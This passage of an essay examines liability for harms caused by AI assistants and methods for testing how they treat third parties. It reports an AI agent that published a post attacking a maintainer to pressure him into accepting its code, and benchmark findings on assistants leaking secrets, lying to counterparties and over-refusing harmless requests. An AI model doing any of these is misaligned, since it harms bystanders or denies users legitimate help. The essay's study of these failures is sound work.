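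Apparent authority can also make someone liable for an agent's lies. In an example from Open Casebook, a man tells customers that a helper will handle the sale of his bike, and the helper falsely tells them it is made of vibranium, a metal from comic books. The owner is liable for the fraud. This rule makes sense because the owner would have kept the profit from the lie.

### Negligent users and defective products

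Responsibility for other wrongs is harder to assign. An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule doesn't apply straightforwardly to an assistant, which isn't an employee or even a legal person. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes both this lack of legal personhood and the difficulty of holding a human liable for what autonomous agents do.

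Responsibility is easy to assign when the user orders the harm, because the assistant is then only a tool. If Ruth has it send Tom's employer the false letter, she has defamed Tom just as if she had typed it herself. If she didn't order the harm, Tom would usually have to show that she was negligent, meaning that she took less care than a reasonable person would. Open Casebook uses the analogy of hiring a pizza driver known to drive blindfolded. Ruth would make a similar mistake if she gave an assistant free access to her email after it had already sent people false accusations.

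The provider can be negligent too, for instance by ignoring reports that its assistant gives out addresses. Under product liability law, an injured person in some cases doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. American courts have long let injured bystanders, as well as buyers, bring these claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead in a case about the death of a teenage user. The parties later settled, so the case didn't establish how far such claims can go.

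The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Muse is due to launch in the EU two days earlier, but an update that changes a product substantially can bring it under the new rules. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property and data. It doesn't cover a lost friendship, a ruined reputation or a leaked secret, which are the harms an assistant is most likely to cause Tom or Ines. Ines may have a separate claim under data protection law.

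Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does, but Tom never agreed to them, so they don't settle the matter either. At most, they determine whether Meta can recover its costs from Ruth.

It makes sense to put the cost on whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. That is Ruth if she asked for the harmful action or ignored a clear warning, and the provider if the assistant did something a sensible user wouldn't have expected. Both should pay if Ruth chose a reckless setting the provider had made easy to choose and hard to understand. Tom can't see the settings or the code, so he should be able to claim from either of them and leave them to divide the cost.

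### Blaming the machine

After its website's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't negligent or that something else caused the harm.

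Defamation cases have gone better for companies so far. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. A company would be in a weaker position if its assistant emailed such a claim to the victim's friends, because they may never have seen the warning.

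The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over allegedly defamatory statements by its AI tools. Calvert explains in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) that the suit uses a novel theory for proving "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The theory apparently relies on statements Google's own chatbot generated about the company, which would be weak evidence given how often models make such things up. Satterfield's *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (2026) covers a University of Tennessee coach's case, which also concerns AI-generated content.

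### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to its code. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands each new contribution. The agent then published a post attacking him by name. Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, The Shamblog, 2026).

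The agent had searched the developer's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. At first nobody claimed responsibility, and the agent kept working. In mid-February its operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder reported that the operator called the project a "social experiment", apologized, and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before it went up.

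There is some doubt about how much the agent did alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged" AI agent and warns that people have previously passed off human activity as the work of agents. If the operator wrote or ordered the post, the operator is its author.

If the operator's account is true, negligence is the natural claim. American judges sometimes test for it by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose reading each post takes $3 worth of the operator's time, one post in 500 would seriously harm somebody, and the average harm is $20,000. Reading a post then prevents $40 of expected harm for $3, so failing to read it is careless. These figures are invented, but the answer would change only if the precaution were very expensive or attacks were very rare. The operator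 had also instructed the agent in writing to have strong opinions and not to back down, which made an attack easier to foresee.

Shambaugh might lose a defamation suit anyway, because defamation requires a false statement of fact and much of the post seems to have been opinion, such as the charge of "gatekeeping". An agent can do a lot of damage with opinions and selected facts, so a rule that only required it to follow the law might not have prevented the post.

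Suing the company behind the model would be difficult too. The operator used models from several providers, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, so Shambaugh would first have to find out which company's model wrote the post. That company could reply that it didn't control the agent's instructions or whether the agent was allowed to publish.

Above all, Shambaugh would need to know whom to sue. Liability does little to deter an operator nobody can find. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the idea of IDs for AI agents. A website that accepts posts or code from agents could require a real person's contact details for each one. It could keep the person's name private, to protect people with good reasons for staying anonymous, but still pass on a complaint at once and suspend the agent if nobody answered.

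## Testing how an assistant treats other people

Lawsuits come only after the harm is done. Providers can catch many problems earlier by testing an assistant on invented people before they release it. A sound test has five steps:

1. List the third parties that each kind of task could affect.
2. Write scenarios in pairs that differ in one important fact, so that the assistant should go ahead in one and hold back in the other.
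3. Score the user's benefit and the third parties' losses separately.
4. Include enough legitimate requests that an assistant can't do well by refusing everything.
5. Run each scenario more than once, because a model can respond differently each time.

### How PrincipalBench works

PrincipalBench, which Li and Shi published in June 2026, mostly tests loyalty to the user, but its design is a good starting point. In each scenario, the principal, or user, gives the agent a task and says what to keep private. The agent then talks to a counterparty, who can't see these instructions and tries to get information or concessions. A language model plays the counterparty, with a set personality and opening line.

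The scenarios cover six types of failure:

| Type | What the agent does wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals something the user wants withheld | Tells a buyer the seller's minimum price |
| Capitulation | Gives up the user's position under pressure | Commits to a software deal because a discount ends at midnight |
| Posture | Weakens the user's position without stating a secret | Hints to a friendly supplier that a firm requirement is flexible |
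| Authoring | Puts a secret in a document | Mentions suspected plagiarism in a letter meant to leave it out |
| Moderation | Betrays a third party's confidence | Tells a director that a witness works in her department |
| Sanity | Refuses a harmless request | Won't give a coworker the user's sourdough recipe |

Li and Shi run every scenario under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets no instructions about loyalty. In the second, it gets seven rules, one of which tells it to treat the counterparty as an "adversarial stranger". Agents given these rules sometimes mistook their own user for the stranger and refused to help. This happened in 9 of 12 extra tests. The third condition therefore adds a tag to each message to identify who the agent is talking to, which cut these refusals to 3 of 12.

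A program searches each conversation for the withheld facts and paraphrases of them. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, act as judges. A judge can flag a conversation for fabrication, deception, acting against the user, revealing the user's private limit, or failing to carry out a legitimate request. Any flag counts as harm, so "harm" here mostly means failing the user. Li and Shi also discard any run in which the agent never replied, since a crashed agent can't leak anything.

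### What 13 models did

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 core scenarios and averaged the results of five rounds. Nine models had harm rates of 19.5% or less. The other four had rates of 46% (GLM-4.6), 53.6% (GPT-5 mini), 71.1% (GPT-5) and 75.3% (Qwen3.5-27B).

The three worst models failed mostly by over-refusing. As a group, they over-refused in 67% of conversations and leaked in 3%, while the nine best over-refused in 14% and leaked in 12%. A test that counted only leaks would have ranked these three as the safest. The seven rules made them refuse even more.

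The rules didn't clearly help Claude Sonnet either. Li and Shi credit the rules with limiting its failures to 21 in 108 tests, or 19.4%, but that total includes the tests without the rules. Of 36 scenarios, Claude Sonnet failed 7 with no rules, 8 with the rules, and 6 with the rules and tags.

### Do fewer leaks mean more refusals?

An agent that can't tell a trick from an honest question can only become more or less cautious with everybody. More caution means fewer leaks but more refusals. Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is a structural limit, because none of their methods reduced both leaks and refusals at once.

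Their main method was to train a small model to imitate a larger one that had the seven rules. They then made five attempts to escape the trade-off:

- Further rounds of this training improved one kind of failure at the expense of another.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, increased the small model's harmful results from 33 to 46 out of 108.
- Another reinforcement learning run looked better at first, but the improvement disappeared when they repeated the test five times.
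- A combination of two reward settings, one that had reduced harm and one that had reduced leaks, did no better than either alone.
- With about four times as much training data, harm on new scenarios rose from 40% to 56%.

A later result makes the limit look less fundamental. *Loyal Agents* describes training a smaller model against a counterparty that tried to infer the user's secrets from each reply, with rewards for both task progress and secrecy. On PrincipalBench's 108 core tests, over-refusals fell from 41.7% to 11.1%, and leaks from 12.0% to 10.2%. The drop in leaks is only two tests and could be chance. But Li and Shi's trained model, twice as large, had over-refused in 29.6% of tests and leaked in 12.0%. The comparison leaves out the 25 scenarios Li and Shi held out of training, so the new model may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

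Instructions alone seem to involve a trade-off. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, gave PrincipalBench's rules to one open-weight model in a different negotiation test. The model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Comparisons between models are more encouraging. Among the 17 open-weight models in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), those most faithful to their users were also the least intrusive, so better judgment can evidently improve both.

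### What PrincipalBench leaves out

Five of the six failure types concern the user's interests or requests. Only moderation concerns a third party's confidences, so a model could do well overall and still treat third parties badly.

Some scenarios reward conduct that outsiders could object to. The user selling a car tells the agent not to mention that it is an AI, which would conflict with the EU's disclosure rules. In the plagiarism scenario, the head of a conference committee wants a rejected author to hear only about weak methods. The agent passes if it hides the suspicion of plagiarism, which leaves the author no chance to answer it. The judges flag deception, but Li and Shi include those flags in the total, so the results don't show how often each model lied to a counterparty.

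People may also pressure an agent in ways that a model playing a counterparty doesn't. Which model plays the counterparty also affects the results. When Li and Shi replaced Claude Sonnet with Gemini 3 Flash, their trained model's harmful results rose from 33 to 49 out of 108.

The judges agreed on all 60 clear cases, but their agreement on the trained model's borderline replies was hardly better than chance. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, harmful results fell from an average of 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108 after training. With Claude Haiku as the judge, they fell from 42.6 to 41.4, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 mini was also one of the 13 models tested, though its judgments didn't obviously favor itself.

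Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for its users. The company has more reason to study failures that hurt its customers than failures that hurt the people its agent calls, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Newer models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants now on sale.

### How certain is 21 out of 108?

Claude Sonnet's 21 failures are a sample of what it might do in other scenarios. If the 108 tests were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true failure rate, the Wilson interval, would be

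$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate of 0.194, $n$ is 108, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 13% to 28%.

But the tests aren't independent, because Li and Shi used each of the 36 scenarios three times. An agent that gives in to a certain buyer without the rules may well give in with them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula for how much this kind of overlap increases the variance of a score:

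$$1+(R-1)\rho$$

$R$ is the number of results per scenario, and $\rho$ measures how alike those results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Zhou and colleagues found a median $\rho$ of about 0.74 when models repeated the same coding problems. If $\rho$ were 0.7 here, the variance would be 2.4 times as large, and the 108 tests would give only as much information as 45 independent ones. The interval would then be roughly 10% to 33%. Correlated results can't explain the large gap between the nine best models and the three worst, but the order within the nine means little.

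Testers can avoid guessing $\rho$ by resampling whole scenarios. A computer draws 36 scenarios at random from the original 36, allowing repeats, keeps all three results for each, and recalculates the failure rate. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the rates. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) uses this method and notes that intervals based on separate attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. The method is still approximate with so few scenarios. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that common formulas fail on small benchmarks, including those with groups of related questions.

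Rerunning the same scenarios helps less than people might expect. Li and Shi report 19.5% for Claude Sonnet over five rounds, give or take 1.5 points, but that margin covers only the variation between rounds on the same 36 scenarios. On the coding problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for a typical model by only 14%. They recommend running each problem two or three times as a pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

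### Writing scenarios about third parties

To adapt PrincipalBench, a tester first needs a list of everyone a task could affect. For Ruth's dinner, that includes Ines, Karim and Tom, the restaurant, and other diners who want a table. Existing research is a poor guide to how much attention each should get. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and counted 123 roles for people other than the main user. Only 23 were for people with no direct involvement, and just 8 were for people who, like Ines, appeared in the user's information.

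The next tests use pairs of scenarios. Suppose Ruth types "tell the group why Thursday is out". In one version, Ines has written that she has a haircut on Thursday and that Ruth can tell the others. In the other, Ines has written that she has medical treatment and wants it kept private. The assistant passes only if it gives the reason in the first version and withholds it in the second, so an assistant that always shares or always refuses fails.

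A pair can also test whether the assistant notices a danger that nobody points out. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with everyday hazards such as allergies and medication. The instructions are harmless, and the agent has to combine two ordinary facts to see the problem. In one version, Ruth could ask her assistant to order satay for the group and mention Tom's peanut allergy. In the other, the allergy would appear only in the group thread. An assistant that protects Tom only in the first version can recognize the danger but doesn't look for it.

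*TrustMI* (2026) includes some requests that affect a specific other person, such as a complaint to a landlord about a neighbor, and others where the risk is the user's own, such as resigning without notice. In the first kind, the assistant has only the user's account. An assistant that objects equally to both kinds isn't showing any special concern for the other person.

### Scoring benefit and harm

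The tester could report each kind of harm separately. *ATBench* (2026) has suitable categories, including harm to privacy, finances, health, and reputation or relationships. Reporting who was harmed also helps. In the attacks on web agents described in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a single success rate hid large differences between harm to users and harm to sellers.

Harms in the same category vary in severity. Under Anthropic's constitution, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude should consider how likely a harm is and whether the person consented. A severity score should also reflect whether the harm is reversible.

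Software can do some of the scoring. Liu puts distinctive details, such as an invented license number, in the user's private information and searches outgoing messages for them. The same method would work for an invented diagnosis in Ines's messages, although it misses hints and paraphrases. To find false statements, *Loyal Agents* had a model flag suspicious replies and people check the flags. At most 3.1% of replies contained a false or misleading statement, with similar rates before and after training.

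The user's benefit also needs more than one measure. Microsoft scores what an agent gets for its user separately from how carefully it works, because some agents do well by luck. Similarly, an assistant that emails a whole group without checking who is on the thread may avoid revealing someone's secret only by luck.

A few simple programs are worth running through the test before any real assistant. In Liu's test, a program that never conceded succeeded in 13% of scenarios, one that accepted the first offer succeeded in none, and a careful program succeeded in 92%. If a program that refuses everything gets a good score, the test needs more legitimate requests.

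### Two assistants on one score sheet

Suppose a tester writes 60 pairs of scenarios, each with a harmless version and a version in which the user could gain at someone else's expense, and runs each version three times. The gains and losses are averages, and the other rows count scenarios in which the problem occurred at least once. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Refuses everything |
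|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain to the user | $30 | $24 | $0 |
| Average loss to third parties | $14 | $5 | $0 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 60 | 1 | 4 | 60 |
| Third party's secret disclosed, out of 60 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| False statement to a third party, out of 60 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone's safety endangered, out of 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assistant A helps its user more than B does, but it also does more harm to others. With a weight $\lambda$ on other people's losses, A scores $30 - 14\lambda$ and B scores $24 - 5\lambda$, so A scores higher only if $\lambda$ is below two-thirds. These scores count only losses that have a price. A provider that forbids lying to third parties would reject A at any weight, and should also look into B's one false statement. A defender of strong loyalty could fairly object that B refused four harmless requests.

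The difference in disclosed secrets could be due to chance. Suppose both assistants disclosed the secret in one scenario, only A did in six, and only B did in one. If the two were equally prone to disclosing secrets, a split at least this uneven would still happen one time in eight. The tester needs more scenarios before saying that B is more discreet.

The zeros for safety are weak evidence too. An assistant that endangered someone in 5% of scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of endangering no one in 60 scenarios. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.

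The tester should keep most of the scenarios private and replace them regularly, because a model may have learned a published test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that after small changes to 89 coding tasks, one model's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and another's from 75.8% to 62.5%.

### Who should set the passing mark?

A provider can reasonably decide how helpful its product must be, since users who find it useless will leave. But the provider is poorly suited to decide how much harm to Tom is acceptable, because Tom isn't a customer. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. In most places, public authorities adopt those codes, and neither the contractor nor the client can waive them.

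An outside body could set maximum rates for the most serious harms, such as helping someone find a person who is hiding from them, and require providers to publish the rest of the score sheet. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), which a Stanford initiative commissioned, proposes a legal framework for testing agents. This standard doesn't come from a company selling assistants, although it focuses on loyalty to the user.

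A regulator may set limits that are too strict, because it gets blamed when an assistant leaks a secret but rarely when one refuses to write a tenant's complaint. A maximum rate for refusing legitimate requests would help correct this. The cost of testing could also favor large companies, unless a public body supplies the test scenarios and runs them for small companies.

People in the third parties' position should help write and grade the scenarios. A restaurant owner knows what a late cancellation costs, and someone who works with victims of domestic abuse knows which harmless-looking questions a stalker asks. Testers could recruit pairs of friends, show both the same message from an assistant, and have one judge it as the user and the other as the person it concerns. The panel should include people who avoid AI, and testers should pay them. Nobody has to hand over real messages, because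 all the people, records and mailboxes in *SEAM* are fictitious.

When panel members disagree about whether a message does harm, the tester should publish the split as well as the average, so providers can see when an assistant should ask first.

### Watching for harm after release

Some harms are too rare for a test to find reliably. If an assistant does something dangerous in one message out of 100,000, a test of 3,000 messages has about a 3% chance of catching it. But if 2.5 million people each send one message a day through the assistant, it will do so about 25 times a day.

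The provider could find those messages by reading everything, but that would expose Ines's secrets, which the search is meant to protect. Other methods are less intrusive. Testers can run the live product on accounts they create for invented users and contacts, much as a company sends mystery shoppers to its stores. The software can also count how often users stop or correct the assistant and send the provider only the totals.

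A complaint route lets third parties report what happened without the provider searching their messages. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for such routes in 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found clear records of what agents did in 37, but a clear way to challenge an action in only one. Companies may have unpublished procedures, but third parties can't use them if they don't know about them. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may only need to know what the agent did, whose authority it claimed, which organization is responsible and how to get a correction.

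Like Shambaugh, the person affected may not know whom to contact. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a badly configured agent floods a service whose operator can see the traffic but not the account behind it. Each message from an assistant could therefore include a link with a reference number. The recipient could use the link to report the message, and the provider could find the matching action without opening the rest of the user's inbox.

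Shi and DiFranzo also cite research showing that records kept for accountability can themselves raise surveillance concerns. A provider could store the type of action, the time and the permission it relied on, and delete the record after a fixed period unless somebody complains. It would keep the text of a message only if the recipient chose to attach it.

Many problems will still go unreported. If the assistant tells Karim about Ines's treatment and Karim says nothing, Ines won't know to complain. Some complaints will also be malicious, such as a harasser's attempt to get his victim's assistant shut off, so the provider shouldn't suspend an assistant just because it draws many complaints. The provider can turn a believable complaint into a new scenario with invented people and test whether the assistant repeats the mistake.
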